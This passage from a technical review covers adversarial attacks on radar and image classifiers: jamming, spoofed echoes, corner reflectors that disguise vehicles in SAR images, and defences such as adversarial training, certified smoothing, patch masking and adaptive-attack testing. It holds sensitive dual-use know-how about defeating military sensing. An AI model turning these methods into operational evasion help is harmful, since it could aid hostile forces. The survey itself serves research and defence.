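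Other methods vary widely in accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method that recognised between 30.7 and 86.8 percent of unknown jamming, and others that exceeded 90 percent when the jamming was at least ten times as strong as the noise. Mixtures of jamming types are harder to recognise because a new type may arrive together with a familiar one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCJC*, use one network to locate each component of the mixture and another to label or reject it. They report better accuracy than existing open-set methods on simulated and experimental data, and warn that some types of jamming may appear only in wartime.

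These tests can establish only so much, because an opponent has good reason to keep its best jamming from anyone collecting training data, and developers therefore have to invent the unknown types they test on. Calatrava and colleagues list overfitting to a particular simulated environment among the main difficulties of learned jamming classifiers. The drop in accuracy on radar images of new ground suggests how large the effect could be, but nobody has published a comparable test with an opponent's real jamming.

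### Varying the transmitted signal

A radar can make its pulses harder to copy by varying them in a way a jammer cannot predict. Suppose it gives each of 256 pulses a random phase and removes that phase on reception. The real echoes are then in phase and add to 256 times the amplitude of one echo. If a jammer responds to each pulse with a copy of an earlier one, the phases do not match, and the 256 copies typically add to only √256, or 16, times the amplitude of one copy. The real target therefore gains a factor of 256 in power over the false one.

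However, the jammer's energy spreads over the range of speeds that the radar measures and raises the background there, which can still hide a weak target. Hunt and colleagues found something similar when they made their test radar start each frame at a slightly random time. The random offset had a standard deviation of 1 microsecond, enough to move a false object by 150 metres, so the attacker could no longer place one accurately. But when the attacker spread clutter over about 1,000 metres of distance instead, the radar still lost the real car.

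Random changes between pulses can smear real echoes as well as false ones, because standard processing works best when successive pulses are alike. Calatrava and colleagues describe more elaborate processing that avoids much of this smearing but needs more computation. Structured codes take less computation to process, but an advanced jammer may learn to predict them. Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercially available car radar of the kind they studied could vary its chirps and frame timing in this way.

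Changing the signal between pulses does little against a jammer that returns the current pulse rather than an earlier one. The mmSpoof device reflects the current pulse, so its reflections preserve whatever code the radar has applied. It still needs the radar's settings to apply the right frequency shift. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that a radar could defeat it by changing each chirp's slope faster than the device can measure. The false object would then appear in the wrong place, but the radar's processing would become much more complex.

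### Comparing receivers and checking motion

A second receiver in another place can test whether a target's apparent position is plausible. In the earlier example, the transmitter is 10 kilometres from the radar, and its delayed copy appears to come from an object at 11.5 kilometres. Suppose a second receiver is 10 kilometres to one side of the transmitter. The signal travels 10 kilometres from the radar to the transmitter, is delayed by the equivalent of 3 kilometres, and travels another 10 to the receiver, for a total of 23 kilometres. For a real object at 11.5 kilometres, the total would be 21.6 kilometres. The 1.4-kilometre mismatch shows that no single object could have caused both readings.

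To remove the mismatch, the attacker would have to know where the receivers are and send each one a copy with a different delay. This makes deception much harder than it is against one radar, but the defence is not absolute. Calatrava and colleagues cite research on groups of jammers that coordinate their signals against radar networks. Even a single radar limits the attacker if it measures direction, because the mmSpoof device cannot change the direction its signal comes from, so the false vehicle always appears in line with the device. A second radar on another frequency band would not detect the false vehicle unless the attacker had equipment for that band too.

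The radar can also check whether a target's movement is physically possible. If an object's distance shrinks by 10 metres every second, its frequency shift should indicate a speed of 10 metres per second. Its echo should also get stronger. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so halving the distance should multiply the power by 16. These checks would catch an attacker who changed only the distance. However, Komissarov's phantom had a matching speed, and the mmSpoof device can adjust both the speed and the strength of a false echo to match its false distance.

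In the MadRadar demonstration, a car appeared to change from driving away at 9 metres per second to approaching at 10. No car can do that between two radar frames, so a tracker could have flagged the change as suspicious. But it might equally have registered one car disappearing behind an obstacle and another coming into view, which happens in ordinary traffic. The phantom emergency stop is harder still to reject because all its readings match those of a braking car, so a motion check strict enough to reject it would also reject a real emergency stop.

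## Reflectors and target recognition in radar images

An opponent needs a transmitter to create a false echo, but can also change what a radar records by placing pieces of metal in the scene. The radar measures the metal correctly, so any error usually arises in the classifier. Most research on this method concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), whose images are detailed enough to distinguish types of vehicle.

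### How SAR forms an image

A radar can separate two objects at different distances if their echoes arrive far enough apart in time. The smallest separation it can detect is c / (2 × B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulate a radar with a bandwidth of 591 megahertz, which can separate objects 25 centimetres apart.

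Separating objects that are side by side is harder because the beam spreads. With a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a one-metre antenna produces a beam about 150 metres wide at 5 kilometres, so a whole convoy could blur together.

SAR solves this by sending out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and storing the echoes, including their phase. As the radar passes a point on the ground, its distance to that point shrinks and then grows, which gives the point's echoes a characteristic sequence of phases. For each pixel, the processor removes the phase sequence expected from that location and adds up the stored echoes. Echoes from that location reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel.

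A longer flight path gives finer detail. With wavelength λ, distance R and a path of length L, SAR can separate objects λ × R / (2 × L) apart. Separating objects 30 centimetres apart at a distance of 5 kilometres requires a path of about 260 metres, which an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers in about five seconds.

### Why software reads the images

A vehicle looks different in a SAR image than in a photograph. Only the side facing the radar returns a strong echo, so the outline is incomplete and changes with the direction of view. The image also contains speckle, a graininess caused by echoes from many small surfaces within one pixel that happen to reinforce or cancel one another. Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubt that a layperson could tell apart the military vehicles in the MSTAR images.

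The supply of images is also growing. Two companies alone were operating 55 SAR satellites in June 2025, by Lemeire and colleagues' count. The RAND team assumes that people can examine only a small share of such data, which leaves the rest to classifiers.

People are less likely to notice an altered object in a SAR image than in a photograph. A zebra-striped truck looks odd to anyone, but few people know what a truck normally looks like in a SAR image. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that an attacker therefore has less need to be subtle. A trained analyst might still notice the change, but if a classifier chooses which images analysts see, they may never see the image of a vehicle it missed.

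### From altered pixels to physical changes

The first attacks on SAR classifiers altered the finished image. Zhang, Qin and colleagues at Fudan University argue that such changes tend to be easy to see, because SAR images contain little detail to hide them in. Their method, SRAW, warps the image instead of adding noise. It divides the image into nine squares, then uses the classifier's gradient to calculate how to shift the centre of each. It allows larger shifts in the background than in the central square, which contains the vehicle.

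When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, SRAW caused eight networks to misclassify an average of 79 percent of the MSTAR images they had previously classified correctly. The older PGD method, which adds noise in small steps, averaged 73 percent. No one can physically bend the ground around a tank in this way, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a physical version of the attack would be difficult, though they suggest that false radar signals might achieve it.

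Making a digital attack less visible can weaken it. In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and Cai (2025) reduced classifiers' average accuracy to 9 percent, but only to 29 percent when they chose settings that balanced the attack's strength against its visibility. They measured visibility with software that estimates how different two pictures look to people. The software is based on judgments of photographs, so it may be a poor guide to what a SAR analyst would notice.

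Attackers may not need real radar images to compute such changes. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) considers an attacker who has only synthetic images and knows nothing about the target classifier. It reports that adjusting the attacker's stand-in model makes the attack transfer significantly better to classifiers of measured images. Keeping radar data secret may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, although this attacker still has to alter the digital image.

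Later researchers tried to restrict the changes to ones a real object could cause. Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) object in *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese survey of these attacks, that much of this work is only "pseudo-physical" because it applies rules about how objects scatter radar pulses to the finished image, without modelling how the radar forms that image. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *SAR-AE-SFP*, but the two papers appear to share an author. Lemeire and colleagues give an independent example, an attack that adds bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow, where there are no pulses to reflect.

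Physical limits seem to make an attack less successful. *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* (2026), a paper from Wuhan, describes an attack that changes only the strength of individual reflections, keeps the changes within the range a radar can record and checks them by simulating the echoes. Its reported success rate averages 36 percent against ten classifiers, less than half of SRAW's. But the attack also changes very few pixels, so the physical limits may not explain the whole difference.

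### Corner reflectors and the viewing angle

Most proposed physical attacks use corner reflectors, which are three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse that bounces off all three plates returns the way it came, because each plate reverses the component of the pulse's direction perpendicular to that plate.

A reflector returns a far stronger echo than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, so it returns as much power as a metal sphere 25 metres across. The reflector appears as a bright spot in the image.

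This strength depends on the viewing angle. A pulse from behind hits the backs of the plates, and one from near the edge of the opening cannot reach all three plates properly. *SARLink* (2024), a study of using reflectors to communicate with satellites, measured the effect with the European satellite Sentinel-1. The satellite views the ground at 30 to 45 degrees from vertical, but most of the study's reflectors pointed straight up. Tilting one towards the satellite roughly tripled the average reflectivity of its patch of ground, from 0.14 to 0.44.

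Someone who wants to change a vehicle's appearance in radar images needs to know where the radar will be or cover many directions. One corner reflector gives a strong echo over about 90 degrees horizontally, so four can cover the full circle. But the vehicle's own echoes also change with the radar's direction, so a bright spot that misleads the classifier from the north may not mislead it from the east. According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier studies avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could aim every reflector at it.

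### RAND's simulation

The RAND team tested whether reflectors interfere with software that must both find and identify vehicles. It used larger radar scenes into which MSTAR vehicles had been pasted, and trained a detection model to locate each vehicle and classify it as one of ten types. The team then simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images.

Without reflectors, the model's mean average precision, which measures both correct labels and accurate boxes, was 57 percent. This is typical of the network design, which scores 40 to 60 percent on a standard test with photographs. The score fell to 32 percent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57 percent with reflectors at random places in the scene. Many confident false detections would have lowered the score, so the model probably rarely labelled a lone reflector as a vehicle.

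The team then retrained the model on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, and its precision on such vehicles returned to 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that placing reflectors on or near an object is a poor way to hide it. They also argue that learned target recognition does not seem to add any weakness to SAR that an opponent would exploit in practice.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The team tested the retrained model only with a reflector in the same central position, not in new positions. The team also tried to find the best positions for three reflectors, but could do so only by checking every location on a few images, and it reports no precision figure for those positions.

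The simulated reflectors may also have been too bright. The team modeled them for a Ku-band radar, which operates at 12 to 18 gigahertz, but MSTAR's radar operated at 9.6 gigahertz. A corner reflector's peak echo grows with the square of the frequency, so the same reflector would return 1.6 to 3.5 times as much power in the Ku band. If the team did not correct for this, the fall from 57 to 32 percent overstates the effect the reflectors would have on MSTAR's radar.

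### The Adelaide study

Lemeire and colleagues looked for arrangements of reflectors that would work from any direction. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical characteristics, but not where the radar will be. For each arrangement, they calculated the reflectors' echoes, including all the ways a pulse can bounce between the plates, and passed them through the same steps a radar uses to form an image. They added the result to real MSTAR images of the vehicle and searched for the arrangement that maximised the average, over many viewing angles, of

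loss(classifier(vehicle image + reflector image), correct label)

The averaging resembles the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. The team measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly without reflectors and incorrectly with them. The main classifier was 99.6 percent accurate on ordinary test images.

| Simulated reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Fooling rate |
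|---|---|---|
| Four, random arrangement | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, computed arrangement | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, computed arrangement | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, computed arrangement | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, computed position | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, computed position | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The team obtained the 99.2 percent by testing each position on the same image used to compute it. Earlier studies also computed and tested their attacks at a single angle, so their high success rates are probably a poor guide to how well the attacks would work against a radar that might approach from any direction.

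The random arrangement shows that adding bright spots is not enough. It does not show how much of the remaining effect requires computing the positions, because random positions can be far from the vehicle. RAND's reflectors had a large effect at the centre of each vehicle, and choosing that position requires no knowledge of the classifier. A better control would have placed reflectors on the vehicle without computing where to place them.

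Some reflector arrangements computed to fool one network also fooled others. An arrangement computed on the main classifier fooled another network, AlexNet, in 76.9 percent of images, a higher rate than on the main classifier itself. The attack succeeded less often with most other combinations of networks. All five networks had been trained on MSTAR, so the test applies to an attacker who has the right data but the wrong network design.

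The study measured the 69.1 percent fooling rate on one vehicle of each type, shown on the same ground in every image, and tested each arrangement on views between those used to compute it. When the computation used views 90 degrees apart instead of 10, the fooling rate fell to 37 percent. Another tank of the same type, with its turret turned or on different soil, might need a different arrangement. Classifiers trained on MSTAR can also rely on the ground around the vehicle, which makes it harder to predict how the attack would work elsewhere.

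The reflector's brightness is also uncertain. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the team could not calculate how bright a 30-centimetre reflector would appear beside a tank. Instead, it set the reflector's peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. The result therefore applies to reflectors of that relative brightness, and real 30-centimetre reflectors could have a stronger or weaker effect.

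The simulation also leaves out pulses that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle's hull, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. Leaving out this blocking probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be. Reflectors must also be placed precisely, which might put them in the way of a hatch or a sensor, and someone would have to realign them if the vehicle shifted.

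### How far the two results conflict

RAND's 32 percent and Adelaide's 69.1 percent measure different things. The Adelaide classifier sorted cropped images of vehicles into ten types, so labelling one kind of tank as another counted as a successful attack. RAND's measure combines missed vehicles, wrong labels and badly placed boxes. Neither figure gives the share of vehicles that a detector would fail to report at all, which matters most for a system that only has to raise an alarm when any military vehicle appears.

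The studies found that reflectors at random positions have little effect, but that well-placed ones can make recognition considerably worse in a model that wasn't trained on images with reflectors. They differ on whether this effect would last. Lemeire and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on images with reflectors, and the RAND team did not compute a new arrangement against its retrained model. Researchers would have to alternate between retraining the model and computing a new arrangement several times to find out whether the attacker or the defender gains the advantage.

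Repeated observation would help the defender. If the four computed reflectors had an independent 69.1 percent chance of success on each pass, they would fool the classifier on three passes in a row 33 percent of the time. Passes from different directions are more likely to be independent than successive video frames, but some vehicles may be easy to disguise from almost every side.

Nobody is known to have tested these attacks against a radar in flight, though armed forces may have done so in secret. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues knew only of digital attacks on MSTAR classifiers, and in 2025 Lemeire and colleagues found no physical demonstration of an attack on SAR recognition. *SARLink* shows that a satellite can detect small reflectors on the ground, but Sentinel-1's images are too coarse to distinguish types of vehicle. A convincing test would need a higher-resolution radar, real vehicles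 with and without reflectors, and passes from several directions.

### Attention, retraining and the first use

The RAND team's practical objection to reflectors is that they attract attention. Bright spots in a SAR image are usually man-made, and conventional software can find them without machine learning. The defender could then send a camera or ask a person to look.

The Adelaide reflectors would be harder to pick out this way, because they are dimmer than the brightest parts of the vehicles. But the vehicles are bright, so a search for bright spots would find them whatever label the classifier gave them. That might be enough to prompt a closer look in an empty desert, but in a city full of metal roofs, vehicles and fences, the same search would produce far too many candidates to check.

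Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to work only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining is easy. But a missed vehicle triggers no alarm, so the defender may learn of the failure only when another source reveals the vehicle.

A single successful deception may not matter much for a surveillance program that photographs the same depot every day, since the next image offers another chance to detect it. But a warning system may have to recognise an event that happens only once, and retraining afterwards would be too late. For such a system, the number of times a trick works is a poor measure of the risk.

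Defenders can prepare for these attacks before an opponent uses them, because most of the research is public. The RAND team advises the US military to reproduce new attacks in simulations or physical tests, and its own retraining used reflectors that no opponent had placed. But this preparation covers only the attacks that developers think of, and the published experiments do not show how well training on one arrangement of reflectors protects against another.

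## Defences inside the classifier and how they are tested

Retraining on a known trick, such as a reflector in the middle of a tank or a new coat of paint, protects a classifier mainly against that trick. Researchers have therefore looked for defences that work against every change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has tried yet. The limit is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker can alter, by how much, and what they know about the system. Many published defences later failed even within their own threat model because their developers had tested them against attacks that were too weak.

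### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises a network's average error on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average error after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The network f_θ, with weights θ, receives an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker adds a change δ, no larger than ε, to the image. L measures the resulting error, and E is the average of that error over the training examples.

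Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of images, the program starts from a small random change and takes several PGD steps. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It computes the next batch's attack against the new weights, so memorising old attacks does not help the network. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

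An invented example shows why this resistance tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A detector can tell drones from birds by their outline and by thousands of faint pixel patterns. The outline alone gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. The patterns add up to a score that averages 2 for drones and −2 for birds, with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent of the outline's. An attacker cannot change the outline but can shift the pattern score by 4. A detector that weights both clues optimally for ordinary inputs is right 99.2 percent of the time without an attack and 9.8 percent under one. Adversarial training would make the detector ignore the patterns, leaving it 95 percent accurate in both cases.

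In a 2018 MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and robustness geometrically. A very accurate network forms a complicated boundary between labels to classify the hardest examples correctly. Those examples then lie close to the boundary, where a small change to the input is enough to change the label the network assigns.

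### Results on a public leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under attack. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these models with ordinary, undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model for each test. The CIFAR-10 image set has ten kinds of object, CIFAR-100 has 100, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs.

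| Test and largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the permitted change is only 4/255, or 1.6 percent of the range from black to full brightness, but the best defended model still gets 38 percent of the attacked images wrong. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

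On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy from 99.5 to 93.6 percent means about thirteen times as many errors on unattacked inputs. Part of this gap comes from comparing different network designs. The defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent, but also work that claims the two can be reconciled.

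Whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If the best ordinary ImageNet model failed on every attacked image, the defended model would make fewer errors overall only when attackers altered more than about 16 percent of the images. A defender might still accept the lost accuracy when attacks are much rarer, because one missed missile can matter more than many misclassified birds.

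The robust accuracies also apply only to the kind of change tested. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another. Training a network to resist tiny changes to every pixel does not make it resist large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for ten leaderboard models when measuring robustness against the worst of several types of change.

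### Adversarial training on radar images

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* applied adversarial training, with perturbations limited to 1/255, to five networks that recognise the vehicles in MSTAR. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images was essentially unchanged, and they kept 70 to 90 percent accuracy under white-box attacks of the same strength. The protection failed almost completely when the attack was three times as strong.

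A corner reflector changes a few pixels by far more than 3/255, so these results provide little evidence about the physical attacks that researchers have proposed against radar. But adversarial training may also reduce the reliance on background that inflates MSTAR scores. Heat maps for some of the images showed that the adversarially trained networks relied less on background and shadow than the ordinary ones, and more on the target's strong reflections. This pattern may not hold generally, and the study did not test the networks on new terrain, which would show directly whether they rely less on background.

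On a harder collection of ship images, adversarial training slightly lowered some networks' accuracy on unaltered images and raised that of others. The researchers suggest the altered images act as extra training data when real examples are scarce. A radar developer therefore cannot assume the loss of accuracy seen with photographs will also occur with radar images.

Goodwin and colleagues tried to make the training changes more realistic by altering the received radar signal instead of the finished image. They then processed the altered signal into an image in the normal way, as they would a real echo. They tested this and two other techniques on 715,000 simulated images of objects with four simple shapes, and report that the techniques could improve robustness and accuracy. However, an opponent may not be able to build or transmit anything that would change the received signal in the same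 way.

Keeping a network's details secret helps more when the network already resists attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models. The best attack on the strongest defence succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, even when the attacker's stand-in model was also defended.

### Certified smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, certified smoothing (also called randomised smoothing) offers proof that even a better attack would fail if its changes to the image stay below a calculated size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has a classifier label every copy, and outputs the most common label.

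Let each colour value run from 0 to 1, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each value, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. If p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. The size of a change is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), where each δ is the change to one colour value. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99 percent agreement it is 2.326, so noise of 0.5 gives a certified radius R of about 1.16.

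The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the original image and one on the altered image. The clouds have the same shape, and they overlap. If a classifier labels nearly every copy in the first cloud "drone", it must therefore also label many copies in the second "drone".

The defender's worst case is a classifier whose errors all lie on the side of the first cloud that faces the second. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement is worse.) Noise along any one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so if 1 percent of the copies get another label, the region of errors begins 2.326σ from the original image. When the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that region, the share of copies still labelled "drone" is Φ(2.326 − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard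 deviations above its mean.

| Size of the change, with noise of 0.5 | Lowest possible share still labelled "drone" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 43 | Practically 0% |

For changes smaller than 1.16, "drone" is still the majority label. The argument does not depend on how the attacker found the change or on the type of network, so a cleverer attack cannot break the guarantee. RobustBench makes an exception to its entry rules for defences with concrete guarantees, and gives a 2019 paper on this method by Cohen and colleagues as an example.

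A patch of 50 × 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. If an attacker changes each by 0.5, the size of the total change is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. This is 37 times the certified radius, so the guarantee does not cover the patch. The patch might still fail to fool the system, but only a test could show that. Within the certified radius, an attacker can change only five colour values by 0.5, which is less than two whole pixels.

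In a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the noise typically has a size of about 194, which is larger than the patch. But the noise points in a random direction, so it usually moves the image by only about 0.5 along the direction of the patch. The patch moves the image by 43 in that direction, or 87 standard deviations of the noise.

Adding more noise would not solve the problem. To certify a change of size 43 at 99 percent agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 19, but the range from black to full brightness is only 1. No classifier could recognise anything in such a picture. Using more copies would also help little, because the radius grows slowly with agreement. If all 100,000 copies received the same label, the defender could certify a radius of only about 1.9 with 99.9 percent confidence.

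*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method needs a lot of computing. In the 224 × 224 picture, a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over all the values moves each one by 0.003, less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The guarantee also protects the classifier's label even when it is wrong, so if snow makes the classifier label 99 percent of the noisy copies of a tank "truck", the guarantee protects that label.

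### Masking suspected patches

A patch can change pixels by any amount, but only in one part of the picture. A defender can exploit this by covering different parts in turn and checking whether the label changes. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, uses this idea to provide a guarantee of robustness to patches.

Take a picture 224 pixels square and a patch no more than 32 pixels square, about 2 percent of the area. A six-by-six grid of overlapping masks, each 64 pixels square, ensures that at least one of the 36 masks covers the patch completely wherever it is. The method then works in three steps:

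1. The classifier labels the picture 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the labels agree, the system outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, the system takes each masked picture that received a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the minority label never changes, the system outputs it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, the system outputs the majority label.

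The output is certain to be correct if the classifier would label the patch-free picture correctly under every pair of masks. One of the 36 masks hides the patch, so at least one label in the first step is correct, and a unanimous label must therefore be correct. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second step, because one of the added masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the picture whose first mask hides the patch has a correct minority label, and that label stays the same under every second mask.

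Testers can check the condition on labelled pictures by trying all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. The system cannot check it in use, because it has neither the correct label nor a patch-free copy of the picture. The guarantee therefore describes a share of the test set and carries over only to similar pictures.

The condition is hardest to meet for small, distant targets. In drone footage where a vehicle spans 29 pixels, a mask 64 pixels wide can hide the whole vehicle, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch, two patches far apart, or a pattern that covers the entire vehicle, such as the striped paint on Russian trucks.

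Masking only the areas that look suspicious takes less computation. In 2023 Bunzel and two colleagues proposed finding patches by their high entropy, meaning unusually irregular pixel values. This leaves most of an ordinary picture uncovered, but an attacker who knows the rule can search for a smoother patch. Foliage and gravel are also irregular, so the system may mask harmless parts of the scene.

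### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also refuse to label unfamiliar inputs, as open-set classifiers of radar jamming do. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026), a review of defences for radar classifiers, gives one such rule. A second model estimates the density p(x), which indicates how common inputs like x are in the training distribution. The system outputs the classifier's most probable label if log p(x) is above a threshold τ, and "unknown" otherwise.

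An unfamiliar input can have high density and so pass a density threshold. Suppose the familiar images consist of 10,000 pixels of independent Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A blank image with every pixel at 0 has the highest density, because 0 is the most likely value for each pixel, so the threshold would accept it. Yet such an image would almost never appear among the familiar ones, whose squared pixel values add up to roughly 10,000 rather than 0.

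Arun and colleagues report that simple density models mistook unfamiliar radar images, such as ships, for known vehicles 42 percent of the time. Estimating the density of a network's internal features instead of raw pixels reduced this to 12 percent. In a comparison of five methods on ship images, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the best method still accepted 10.6 percent of unfamiliar images and the worst accepted 28.4 percent.

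How the system handles refused inputs matters as much as its error rate. If it ignores them, an opponent can hide a vehicle by making it look strange, which is easier than making it look like something specific. If every refusal raises an alarm or goes to an analyst, the opponent can flood the defenders with odd but harmless objects.

Deliberate attacks are harder to reject than natural oddities because the attacker can search for inputs that pass the check. In *面向雷达图像分类模型的两步式对抗样本检测技术*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024) propose a two-step check for altered radar images. The first step looks for unusual patterns in an image's spatial frequencies. The second passes the remaining images to two networks, one with adversarial training and one without. They report detecting at least 95.73 percent of altered images, but it is unclear from their abstract whether the attacker knew about the check. This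 matters because Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers who knew the defence could evade all ten detection methods they examined.

Refusal is safer when it is based on something the attacker does not control. Shaya's proposal to refer radar images taken from unfamiliar angles to an analyst meets this condition, because altering the scene does not change the radar's measurement of its own position. However, it would not catch a disguised vehicle seen from a familiar angle.

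### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more resistant. The attack then fails in the test even though a change that would fool the classifier exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding is a simple example. Consider again the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, whose score falls by 2 when an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 in the harmful direction. Suppose the defender now rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and a test that used only FGSM would make the defence look perfect.

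The rounding only appears to protect the classifier. Changing each pixel by 0.02 moves about one in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels then changes by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, so the score falls by about 2. The attacker only has to calculate the direction of the change as if there were no rounding.

Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, let an attack change every pixel by any amount. Such an attack can replace the whole picture, so it should reduce accuracy to 0 percent. One network still scored 16 percent, so the attack was failing to find changes that must exist. The researchers attribute the problem to the attack's error formula.

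A result that conflicts with similar studies is another reason for suspicion. The review by Arun and colleagues lists an undefended network that kept 52.1 percent accuracy on radar images under PGD with a limit of 8/255. In the study of five MSTAR networks, PGD reached its full effect on undefended networks already at 3/255. The two may have scaled the images differently, but a weak attack in the first would also explain the difference. Until someone resolves this, the 78.0 percent that the review gives for its best defence is hard to interpret.

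### Attackers who know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set out how to test for this problem. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again.

The paper also recommends running several attacks on each image and counting the classifier as wrong if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first 50 of 100 test images and another fools it on the other 50. Accuracy is 50 percent against either attack alone, but 0 percent against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

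The researchers applied this approach to nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks got around all seven, according to the summary in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen newer defences and broke all of them.

By 2020 many developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In one case the developers reported mainly on an attacker who was unaware of the defence, a test that is useful only as a sanity check, according to the 2020 paper. Their adaptive attack did hardly better than the one that ignored the defence, which should have warned them that it was poorly designed. The adaptive attack computed several ineffective changes separately and averaged them. The paper suggests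 averaging the gradients at each step instead, so that the whole search takes the defence into account.

A high score against standard attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because the defences that failed also had high scores. These failures do not show that every defence is worthless. Both papers attacked a selection of published defences, and adversarial training has continued to withstand adaptive tests, though it has known drawbacks.

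*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to remove the attacker's changes. One compression model did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed when the attacker calculated gradients through a smoother stand-in. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using its own gradients were usually the strongest, as expected when nothing masks them. However, when the attacker's changes were limited to 16/255, a stand-in sometimes worked better, so some masking may remain.

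Developers can partly automate checks for gradient masking. *Auto-ART* reports that its check recognised 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 64 percent. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that it may overestimate a defence's robustness, and records the best-known result for each model. For language models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises much academic work on hidden malicious instructions for still testing defences against attackers who do not adapt.

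### The radar defence of March 2026

Shen and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on their range-profile classifier to 9.2 percent by combining three defences. They trained the classifier with a fast form of adversarial training, placed a denoising network before it, and added an anomaly check after it. Together, the defences lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 2.1 percentage points and increased processing time by less than 20 percent.

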